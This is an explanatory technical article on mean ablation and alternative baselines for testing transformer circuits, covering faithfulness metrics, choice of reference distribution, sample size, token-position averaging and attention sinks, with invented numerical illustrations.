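# Mean ablation and its alternatives in transformer circuit discovery

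## What is a circuit, and why does testing one require a replacement value?

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers believe is responsible for one task. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher disables everything outside it, runs the model, and compares the output with that of the intact model. Disabling a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects the result of the test.

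### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) that starts as an embedding, a representation of the token there. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers containing two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

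Circuit research depends on one feature of this design, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out in detail. Each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer *i* as

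$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where *r* is the residual stream, *a* the output of the layer's attention heads and *m* the output of its MLP. The attention term is itself a sum with one part for each head, since the heads in a layer run in parallel. The input to a component in layer 10 therefore still contains whatever a head in layer 2 added, unless something in between has written the opposite and cancelled it.

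*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats the model as a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows that run from input to output and never form a loop. A node is a component such as an attention head or an MLP, and an edge carries one node's output to another node's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, edges connect nodes in distant layers as well as adjacent ones.

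Much of the work in this field uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. This figure counts three separate inputs for each head: the query and the key, which together determine the positions the head takes information from, and the value, which determines what it takes. The number of edges depends more on the number of layers and heads than on the number of parameters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the graph of Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, has about 10,000 edges, while that of the smaller Pythia-410m has 81,000 because the model has more layers and heads.

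Researchers can also divide the graph into smaller nodes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. If each node is a head or an MLP, these models have between 234 and 1,188 nodes. If every neuron inside the MLPs is a separate node, they have between 229,376 and 350,208. Arora and colleagues also separate nodes by token position, counting the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. A circuit that specifies positions is a narrower claim, for example that a head matters only at the fourth token.

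It may seem odd that one can cut an edge while the node it comes from stays in place, given that the model's code computes only one running sum. The sum has a separate term for each earlier node, however, and a researcher can change a single term for a single receiver. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, slightly adapted, the input to node *v* becomes

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right],$$

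where the sum runs over all earlier nodes *u*, $z_u$ is the output of *u* in the current run, $z'_u$ is a replacement, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* stays and 0 if the researcher cuts it. Node *u* goes on computing its output, and every other receiver whose edge is intact gets that output unchanged. Removing the node altogether amounts to cutting all its outgoing edges at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that this blunter intervention touches many causal pathways and can have side effects that cutting one edge avoids.

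### A task and its scores

A circuit is specific to a task, and the most studied task is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A simple solution is to give the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. They found that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases.

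Sentences of this kind are clean prompts. Most experiments pair them with corrupted prompts, which keep the same form but change the detail that determines the answer. Experiments on IOI use several corruptions. Wang and colleagues fill the template with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and no completion is clearly right. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

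To score a run, researchers mostly use the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI, and on a single prompt that value would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. They also warn that it can mislead, because the difference grows when the wrong name's logit falls, even if the right name's logit doesn't rise.

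The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\, \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Here *P* is the intact model's distribution over next tokens *t* and *Q* is the distribution after the intervention. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose an intervention makes the model shift most of its probability to words that are not names, while "Mary" stays 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference would stay the same, but the KL divergence would rise. Improvements also increase the divergence, because it measures any departure from the original model. For example, some heads work against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model. The drawback, as Heimersheim and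 Nanda observe, is that KL divergence is also affected by variation unrelated to the task.

### Why a component cannot simply be deleted

Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 small would complete the sentence without one of its heads. The layers after that head still need an input, and leaving the head's term out of the sum gives them the same input as replacing its output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. If a head's output is always close to 5 in some dimension, training has fitted the later weights to inputs that contain this 5. Setting the output to zero removes this constant, which carries no information about the sentence, along with the small variations around it that do.

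Ablating a component means replacing its activation (its output during a run) so that it no longer carries its usual information about the input. The replacement value is called the baseline. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablation can damage performance. Ablation deletes the information the component carried, and the baseline may also insert information. Inserted information can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or combine signals that do not belong together, which produces activations unlike any that occur on real inputs. Such activations are called off-distribution. The measured damage includes both effects, but only the damage from deletion shows what the component contributed.

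Researchers commonly use five kinds of baseline. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average activation over a chosen set of inputs, called the reference distribution. Noise baselines add random numbers to the activation or to the token embeddings from which the model computes it. Resampled baselines are activations from a run on another input. In resample ablation that input is drawn at random, and in counterfactual patching it is a corrupted version of the prompt under test, though some papers call both methods resample ablation. Learned baselines are constants fitted to the task. Optimal ablation, for example, uses gradient descent to search for the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss.

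### One component or the whole complement

Researchers put ablation to two different uses, which Heimersheim and Nanda call exploratory and confirmatory.

In exploratory work they ablate one component at a time to estimate how important it is. Li and Janson write the importance of a component *A* in a model *M* as

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M),$$

where $M^{\setminus A}$ is the model with *A* ablated and *P* is a measure of performance, in their case the expected loss. A large gap suggests that the component matters for the task. The rest of the model runs as usual, apart from the consequences of that one change.

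Confirmatory work starts from a finished proposal for a circuit. The researcher ablates the complement, everything in the model outside the circuit, and checks whether the circuit can still do the task. This changes far more of the model than ablating a single head does. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges of GPT-2 small, so testing such a circuit replaces the signal on roughly 32,000 edges and leaves a few hundred intact. A baseline that does little harm in one head may do much more when applied to nearly every component at once.

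The first use cannot replace the second, because components interact. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, either of which is enough to produce the output. Ablating either one alone has no effect because the other still works, so a one-at-a-time search would miss both. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the main heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

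Researchers sometimes ablate the circuit itself and leave the complement running. This measures the importance of a set of components instead of one, and it tests whether the circuit is necessary, whereas ablating the complement tests whether it is sufficient. Li and Subramani compare the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, because removing any large set of components is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat.

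### Two formulas for faithfulness

Faithfulness is the standard measure for the confirmatory test. It expresses how closely the circuit, run with its complement ablated, matches the full model on the task. In its plain form it is a ratio of two scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)}{m(M)},$$

where *m* is usually the average logit difference, *C* the circuit with its complement ablated and *M* the full model. Miller and colleagues call this quantity the logit difference recovered. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI reaches 87% by this measure. Values above 100% are possible, if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and so are values below zero, if it favours the wrong one.

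The plain ratio takes no account of what the model can do with no circuit at all. If every component is ablated and the output still leans towards the correct token, a useless circuit will get some credit. The normalised form corrects for this by subtracting the score of the fully ablated model, written ∅, from both terms:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

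Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this version in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and credit it to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Its scores are easier to interpret because 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 means it has the same logit difference as the full model. The plain ratio doesn't work with KL divergence because it would require dividing by the full model's divergence from itself, which is zero. Conmy and colleagues use the average divergence as the score.

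The two formulas can give different numbers for the same circuit. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has a logit difference of 2, plain faithfulness is 50%. If the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 1, normalised faithfulness is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 33%. If the baseline instead comes from corrupted prompts in which the names have changed roles, replacing every edge is equivalent to running the model on the corrupted prompt. The logits of the right and wrong names then roughly swap, giving a logit difference near −4. If the circuit still scores 2, its normalised faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%. The baseline affects normalised faithfulness both by changing how well the circuit performs and by setting the zero point of the scale.

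## How is mean ablation done, and which inputs should the mean be taken over?

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference distribution. For a node *u* the average is

$$\mu_u = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\left[ z_u(x') \right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_u(x'_i),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution, $z_u(x')$ is the output of *u* when the intact model runs on the input $x'$, and $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ are the inputs that the researcher draws from the distribution. In Hanna and colleagues' formula for cutting an edge, $\mu_u$ takes the place of $z'_u$.

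### The procedure

The researcher first runs the intact model on the reference inputs and records the output of every component to be ablated. Averaging these outputs gives one vector per component, or one per component and token position. The researcher can keep a running total instead of storing every activation. In GPT-2 small, each of the 156 heads and MLPs adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so their averages total about 120,000 numbers per token position.

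The researcher then runs the model on each test prompt, adding the stored average to the residual stream in place of the ablated component's output. Later components compute as usual from the changed stream. The researcher scores each output, for example by its logit difference, and averages the scores over all prompts.

The stored averages come from runs in which nothing was ablated. If an experiment ablates everything outside the circuit, an ablated head in layer 9 is set to its average from runs where layers 0 to 8 worked normally, even though most of those layers are also ablated in the test run. Components inside the circuit recompute their outputs from a mixture of what the rest of the circuit computes in that run and the constants that replace everything else.

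*Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train language models to reason, gives a useful way to see what the substitution does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into two parts:

$$z_u(x) = \mu_u + \delta_u(x).$$

A component's activation on an input *x* is the sum of the reference mean and the deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Changing the reference inputs therefore changes which information counts as mean and which as deviation.

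### Early uses

An early use of mean ablation is in *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which measures how much each filter (a unit that detects one pattern anywhere in an image) contributes to the accuracy of a convolutional image classifier. The paper uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of adding a filter to many subsets of the other filters. Computing it requires running the network many times with large parts disabled.

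One paper disabled a filter by fixing its output at the mean over a set of validation images. Unlike replacing the output with zeros, this stops information from flowing through the filter without changing the average signal from its layer. The paper somewhat confusingly calls this "zeroing out".

Ghorbani and Zou tried this on Inception-v3, a classifier with 17,216 filters. Fixing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Fixing twenty random filters made no difference, which suggests that substituting a mean does little harm in itself, at least when it affects a small part of the network.

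Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for the IOI circuit in 2022. They describe it as similar to a bias correction that Nanda and Lieberum had used that year. A bias is a constant that a neural network layer adds to its output whatever the input is. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they tentatively suggest that this was because later components use average outputs as an implicit bias. Li and Janson list several studies from 2023 and 2024 that also used the mean, including Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits.

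### What the mean removes and what it keeps

The argument about biases gives a reason to prefer an average to zero, but it doesn't determine which inputs to average over. For that, Wang and colleagues rely on a second observation, that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference distribution and preserves information that is constant across it. In their example, a head outputs names. Averaging removes the particular name, which changes from prompt to prompt, but keeps the fact that the head is outputting a name.

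A small invented example makes the consequences easier to follow. Suppose that a head's output at the last token has three coordinates:

- The first is 2 when the head is outputting a name, which it does on every prompt considered here.
- The second identifies the name. It is +1 for one name and −1 for another, and the two are equally common.
- The third is 1 if a name is repeated in the prompt and 0 if all the names are different.

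On an IOI prompt the head might output (2, +1, 1). A researcher who ablates it could substitute any of these values:

| Baseline | Value substituted | Information removed | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | all of it | none |
| Mean over IOI prompts | (2, 0, 1) | which name | a name is being output; a name is repeated |
| Mean over three-name prompts | (2, 0, 0) | which name; a name is repeated | a name is being output |

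With zero ablation, later components no longer receive the information that a name comes next. If they need it, the circuit has to include a component that provides it. The researcher may not want to explain that component, since the indirect object identification (IOI) task is to choose the right name, and predicting that a name comes next is only background to it.

The IOI mean has the opposite problem. The third coordinate is 1 on every IOI prompt, so it is also 1 in the mean. An ablated head would still indicate that a name is repeated, even though detecting the repetition is part of the task.

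### Why Wang and colleagues used three-name prompts

Wang and colleagues judged that an average over indirect object identification (IOI) prompts would leave too much helpful information in the ablated heads. They instead averaged over prompts with the same grammatical structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They took each average only over prompts from the same template, so that each token position kept its grammatical role.

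The circuit's structure shows how much task information the IOI mean could retain. Wang and colleagues propose that some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others pass this information to the last token, where it makes the heads that copy a name to the output favour "Mary" over "John". The information passed on includes the position of the first "John", which Wang and colleagues found had a greater effect than the identity of the name.

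Suppose a researcher averages over IOI prompts from one template, all with the names in the same order. The first mention of the repeated name is then always in the same position, so the mean retains that position. If the researcher left the detecting heads out of the circuit, their average activations would still supply the position that later heads need. The circuit might therefore pass the test without the step that finds the repeated name. Three-name prompts contain no repetition, so their average can't supply that position.

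However, the three-name mean isn't completely neutral, because later components receive a third coordinate of 0 when no name is repeated. On an IOI prompt, the ablated heads therefore provide evidence against a repetition while the heads in the circuit provide evidence for one. In Li and Janson's terms, the baseline deletes information about the repetition but also inserts some misleading information.

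With this baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 26 attention heads, each active only at certain token positions. The circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They replaced the other pairs with their three-name means and ran the model on IOI prompts. The intact model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was off by 0.46, or 13%, which gives the 87% faithfulness.

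Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs running, so the result doesn't show that the 26 heads can do the task alone. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

In a transformer, information about the names can reach the last token only through attention heads, so replacing every head's output with its three-name mean would make the model produce the same logits for every prompt from a given template. Either name is equally likely to be the right one, so the average logit difference would be close to zero. The plain and normalised formulas for faithfulness should therefore nearly agree in this set-up, but not with baselines that favour the wrong name.

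Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads. Its gap was smaller, at only 0.1, but they preferred the larger circuit because the simpler one did worse on completeness. When they ablated further heads in both the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model often kept much more of its performance, which meant that the simpler circuit lacked components the model could use.

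### Task data, corrupted data and general text

A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it specifies the reference distribution, meaning the inputs over which the mean is taken. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) includes this in its definitions by evaluating a circuit together with a "patching setting", which specifies what to replace and where the replacement values come from. Recent papers average over inputs from the task itself, corrupted or contrasting prompts, or general text.

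The mean can be taken over inputs from the task itself. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) did this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, where they looked for the neurons that three Llama 3 models use for the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They averaged activations over a large set of number pairs and stored the results in what they call a mean cache. Prompts in the three formats differ in length, so they aligned them at the final token before averaging.

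The task mean works better here than it would for IOI. The numbers and the answer change between arithmetic prompts, so an average over many prompts contains little information about any particular sum. The average probably still indicates that the next token should be a number, but Naganna and colleagues were looking for the neurons that compute the answer. In IOI, every prompt repeats a name, and the model needs that repetition to solve the task, so the task mean would retain it. Task data are a reasonable reference only when all the information the circuit is supposed to process varies between prompts.

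For single components, the choice of inputs may make little difference, even in IOI. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, first with the mean over IOI prompts and then with the mean over prompts with random distinct names. When components were ranked by the increase in loss, the rank correlation with counterfactual patching was 0.825 for the IOI mean and 0.833 for the distinct-name mean. The losses were also similar in size. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from the IOI mean and 31.7% of the loss from the distinct-name mean.

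This comparison can't settle the question for whole circuits. When a researcher ablates one head, the other heads that detect repetition still work, so it hardly matters whether the ablated head's mean still encodes that a name is repeated. Ablating the circuit's complement replaces the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with constants at once. If the circuit has no head that detects repetition, those constants are the only source of that information.

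**Corrupted and contrasting data.** Wang and colleagues took the mean over their three-name prompts, and other researchers have used the same approach for other tasks. Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with zero ablation, then repeated them with mean ablation, averaging over the corrupted inputs for each task.

The corruption determines what such an average removes. Hanna and colleagues' corruption of IOI leaves no name repeated, so in the three-coordinate example the mean is (2, 0, 0), as for Wang and colleagues' prompts. Zhang and Nanda's corruption repeats "Mary" instead of "John", so the third coordinate is still 1 and the mean is (2, 0, 1), the same as over IOI prompts. If all the prompts have their names in the same order, the mean also contains the position of the wrong name, because this corruption repeats the other name. It was designed for patching between paired prompts,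 and averaging over it would give a different baseline from the three-name mean.

The mean can also be taken over inputs from a related task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which every example sum in the prompt is one too high and the model has to continue the pattern. To ablate the heads that seemed to add the extra one, the paper replaced their outputs with their mean output at the final "=" over 100 examples of ordinary addition. Ordinary addition includes everything in the task except the extra step, so the mean should preserve what the heads contribute to the addition itself.

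After the ablation, the model always gave the ordinary sum and never the off-by-one answer. Zero ablation and the paper's own method, which uses a different replacement value for each input, produced the same result. This is good evidence that the heads are necessary for the extra step, but weaker evidence that the baselines are equivalent, because accuracy can't show further differences between them once it reaches 0% or 100%.

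The mean can be taken over general text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took it over their models' whole pretraining distribution. They trained small transformers with most weights set to zero, then searched them for circuits for 20 simple programming tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

Suppose the head in the three-coordinate example outputs a name at one in twenty positions in ordinary text. Its first coordinate is 2 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so its mean over general text is 0.1. For this coordinate, ablating with the general-text mean has almost the same effect as zero ablation. But if another coordinate is close to 5 on nearly all text, ablating with the general-text mean preserves that constant, whereas zero ablation removes it.

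A mean over task prompts keeps two kinds of constant information. The first is present on almost any input and is the most likely to serve as a bias for later layers. The second is constant only because the task's prompts resemble each other. A mean over general text keeps the first kind and largely removes the second, so the circuit has to include more of the process by which the model recognises the task.

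The more general the text used for the mean, the more components a circuit may need. Gao and colleagues trained their models only on Python code, so their mean activations retain whatever is common to all Python. For a model trained on a mixture of prose and code, the mean would retain much less of this, and a circuit for the same task might need components that recognise the programming language.

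The same averages can serve for every task, but they may fit badly with the rest of a particular prompt. For example, in the middle of a sentence that clearly calls for a name, the ablated head would give almost no sign that a name is coming. *Thinking Sparks!* recommends nearly the opposite, a reference distribution that ideally matches the test prompts in token position and template.

### How many reference inputs are needed?

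In practice the researcher estimates the mean from a finite sample, and the estimate has an error. If a coordinate of the activation has standard deviation σ across the reference distribution, then the standard error of its average over *n* independent inputs is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error of the mean is 0.38σ with 7 inputs and 0.1σ with 100. Halving it takes four times as many inputs. With only one input, the "mean" is the activation from another input drawn at random, so the ablation is a resample ablation. Increasing *n* moves the baseline from a resampled activation towards the true mean.

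According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used only about seven examples per template, a small enough sample to distort the mean. In the three-coordinate example, the name coordinate is +1 or −1 on each prompt, so its average over seven prompts can't be zero and is off by at least 1/7, or 0.14. In 45% of samples the split is five to two or more uneven, which gives an error of at least 3/7, or 0.43. The substituted value might then be (2, 0.43, 0), which still points weakly to one of the names.

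Errors of this kind don't necessarily cancel out across the model, because researchers normally compute all the averages from the same reference prompts. If one name is too common in that sample by chance, the average for every head that copies names will lean towards it. A test that ablates everything outside the circuit inserts all these averages at once.

Miller and colleagues varied the number of three-name prompts used to compute the averages and found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as the number increased. The most likely explanation is that averages from small samples still contain traces of particular prompts, which interfere with the circuit, and that these traces fade in larger samples. Resample ablation, which uses a single input, scored lower than mean ablation in their experiments, which is consistent with this explanation.

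The 87% figure therefore depends partly on sample size, and the same circuit would score higher with more reference prompts. Two papers that both report mean ablation over three-name prompts may have incomparable scores if one used 7 prompts per average and the other used 100. The total size of the reference set can also be misleading, because 100 prompts spread over 15 templates and averaged within each template give only about seven prompts per average.

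The right sample size depends on the experiment, since σ differs between components and some tasks are more sensitive to errors than others. A simple check is to double the reference set and see whether the score changes. Each additional reference input requires one run of the model, which usually takes little compute compared with the search for the circuit.

### Keeping reference and test inputs apart

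A related problem arises if the test prompts are also in the reference set. Suppose that a prompt *x* is one of the *n* inputs in the average. Its own activation then contributes 1/*n* of the baseline, and the expected value of the average is

$$\mu_u + \frac{1}{n}\,\delta_u(x).$$

If the mean includes the prompt being tested, the ablated component retains a fraction of the information that the ablation should remove. That fraction is 1% with 100 reference inputs, which may be negligible, but 14% with 7. Every component outside the circuit would retain the same fraction, so a small amount of the prompt's information could reach the output by paths outside the circuit. The mean would also fail Li and Janson's condition for what they call total ablation, that the replacement value must be independent of the input.

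Separate data sets avoid this. Ghorbani and Zou split the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, in half, using one half for validation and the other for testing. Naganna and colleagues built their mean cache from number pairs that did not occur in the evaluation prompts. They also ranked the neurons for each operation and format on one set of 100 prompts and tested the resulting circuits on a different set of 100.

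## Should the mean be taken at each token position or over all of them?

A component produces one activation for every token in the prompt. A researcher who has chosen the reference distribution therefore still has to decide whether to average each position separately or all positions together. Write $z_{u,j}(x)$ for the output of node *u* at position *j* on input *x*. The position-wise mean is

$$\mu_{u,j} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\left[ z_{u,j}(x) \right],$$

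with a separate vector for every position. The pooled mean is a single vector. If every prompt has *T* tokens, it equals the average of the position-wise means:

$$\bar{\mu}_u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mu_{u,j}.$$

If the prompts differ in length, averaging over all their tokens gives long prompts more weight than short ones.

### What each average removes

The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, shows the difference between the two. It splits the variance of any quantity measured in several groups into the variance inside the groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Here the groups are token positions. For one coordinate of the activation, with *J* a position drawn at random,

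$$\mathrm{Var}(z_{u,J}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_J\left[\mathrm{Var}(z_{u,J} \mid J)\right]}_{\text{within positions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_J(\mu_{u,J})}_{\text{between positions}}.$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts at the same position, such as which name appears there. The second comes from positions differing from each other in the same way in every prompt. Position-wise mean ablation removes only the first term, because the substituted values still vary by position. Pooled mean ablation removes both, because the component then outputs the same vector everywhere.

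If a head's average output in one coordinate is 4 at the first of five positions and 0 at the other four, the pooled mean is 4/5, or 0.8, which is not the head's average output at any position. The variance between positions is 16/5 − 0.8², or 2.56. If the output also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 at each position, the variance within positions is 0.25, so about 91% of the total variance is positional. Replacing the output with the pooled mean removes all of this positional variance, while using the position-wise mean preserves it.

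The pooled mean also adds 0.8 at four positions where the head normally adds nothing. Later components that use the 4 to recognise the first position now receive 0.8 there instead. These changes can make activations off-distribution even if the pooled mean is exact.

Whether to preserve positional information depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. With position-wise means, an ablated head's output still carries information about its position in the sentence, so the circuit doesn't need components that compute position, though it may need them with a pooled mean. Miller and colleagues' clearest example of a circuit that depends on the baseline uses an edge that carries only positional information.

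### Data and prompt length

Pooling over all positions gives a more precise estimate of the mean when the reference set is small. A hundred prompts of 15 tokens give 100 activations for each position-wise mean but 1,500 for the pooled mean. The standard error would fall by a factor of √15, or nearly 4, if all those activations were independent and equally variable. Tokens in the same prompt influence each other, so the real gain is smaller.

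The pooled mean can also be applied to a prompt of any length. Position-wise means exist only for positions that the reference prompts reach, and they are useful only if a position has a similar role in each prompt. One extra word can break this alignment. Li and Janson compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of", where "not" shifts every later token by one position. They discuss this shift as an obstacle to patching between prompts, but it is also a problem for position-wise means.

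When Li and Janson ablated single components on IOI, they took a separate mean at each position over 20,000 prompts. The prompts differ in length, so few reach the last positions, and the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would be that prompt's own activation, which identifies it. They therefore pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. The last token, where the model predicts the name, always falls in this pooled range, so their baseline is least position-specific at the token that matters most for the answer.

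For whole circuits they went further and fitted one constant per component for all positions except the first. They started the fit from the average over positions after the ninth, because early positions may be atypical. They argue that studying ordinary text instead of templates will require baselines that ignore position. Their constant gave lower losses than position-specific versions of other ablation methods, but they had used gradient descent to minimize its loss, so a plain mean pooled over positions might do much worse.

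### Why the first token is a special case

In most language models, many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to that head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which attention blends the information at different tokens too thoroughly.

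*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how activations at a sink can reach the thousands in a few coordinates of the residual stream. The model rescales the input to each attention block, which turns this spike into a nearly constant vector that contains little information about the token.

One such spike can distort a pooled mean. If an MLP adds 1,500 to one coordinate at the first of 15 positions and nothing at the others, its pooled mean is 100. Ablation then sets the MLP's contribution to 100 at every position, which removes most of the spike from the first token and adds a smaller one to every other token. Heads that relied on the first token as an attention sink could lose it, and they might start using ordinary words as sinks.

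Li and Janson put the same padding token at the first position of every prompt. In this kind of transformer, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the padding token are identical on every prompt. Because these activations contain no information about the input, Li and Janson regard them as part of the model's structure and skip the first position in zero ablation and optimal ablation. Their position-wise mean needs no exception, because replacing these activations with their mean leaves them unchanged. A researcher who uses a pooled mean would have to exclude the first position from both the average and the ablation.

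This solution assumes a shared first token. Many models have a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that can serve as one, but researchers don't always include it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that models trained with BOS always at the start lost the sink when BOS was missing at test time, while models trained without it formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports sinks at the first position in models that have no BOS token. Reference and test prompts should therefore either all include BOS or all omit it, because otherwise the means come from heads that are working differently than they do on the test prompts.

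Both the first position and the BOS token contribute to attention sinks. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested this in three models by swapping BOS with the token at the 16th position. A sink appeared at BOS in its new position, and another still appeared at the start of the sequence, though the strength of the one at the start varied between models. In general text with BOS tokens between documents, skipping only the first position may therefore leave some sinks in the average.

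### Aligning the prompts

The simplest way to make positions comparable is to average within one template, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Their names, places and objects are all single tokens, so every prompt from a template has the same length. Across templates, the same position can hold different kinds of words. Li and Janson quote two IOI prompts that begin "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone" and "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument". Counting the comma as a token, the fourth token is a name in the first and "and" in the second.

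An average over both templates at that position would mix what a head does at a name with what it does at a conjunction, and the result isn't necessarily neutral. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) similarly argues that the average of activations from right and wrong answers doesn't represent medium confidence, just as the average of the embeddings of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't mean "mediocre".

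Averaging within templates requires a separate set of means for each template, each estimated from only a fraction of the data. The method also doesn't extend to text without templates.

Naganna and colleagues aligned their symbolic, code and word-problem prompts at the final token, indexing each position by its distance from that token both when they averaged activations and when they substituted the means. This suits their task because the model answers immediately after the final token. They had also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the activations, and found that the predictions first became reliable at that token.

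When prompts are aligned at the final token, earlier positions match less closely. A few tokens before the end, a symbolic sum may have an operand where a word problem has an ordinary word. The first token also falls at different positions when prompts differ in length. It may be eight places from the end of a short prompt, where a longer prompt has an ordinary word, so the average for that position can mix attention-sink activations with those of ordinary words. Aligning at the final token but treating the first token separately would avoid this mixing.

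**Labelled roles.** A researcher can also label the important tokens by role and ignore their numerical positions. Wang and colleagues label five: the indirect object ("Mary" in the usual example), the first mention of the subject ("John"), the token after it, the second mention of the subject, and the last token. These labels apply to all 15 templates.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used labels of this kind for longer and more varied prompts. Each prompt describes objects in seven boxes, then adds, removes or moves some of them, and ends with a question about what one box contains. The paper assigns groups of heads to the last token, to the box's number in the question, and to the previous mention of that box. The previous mention can be almost anywhere in the text, but the label still refers to the same role.

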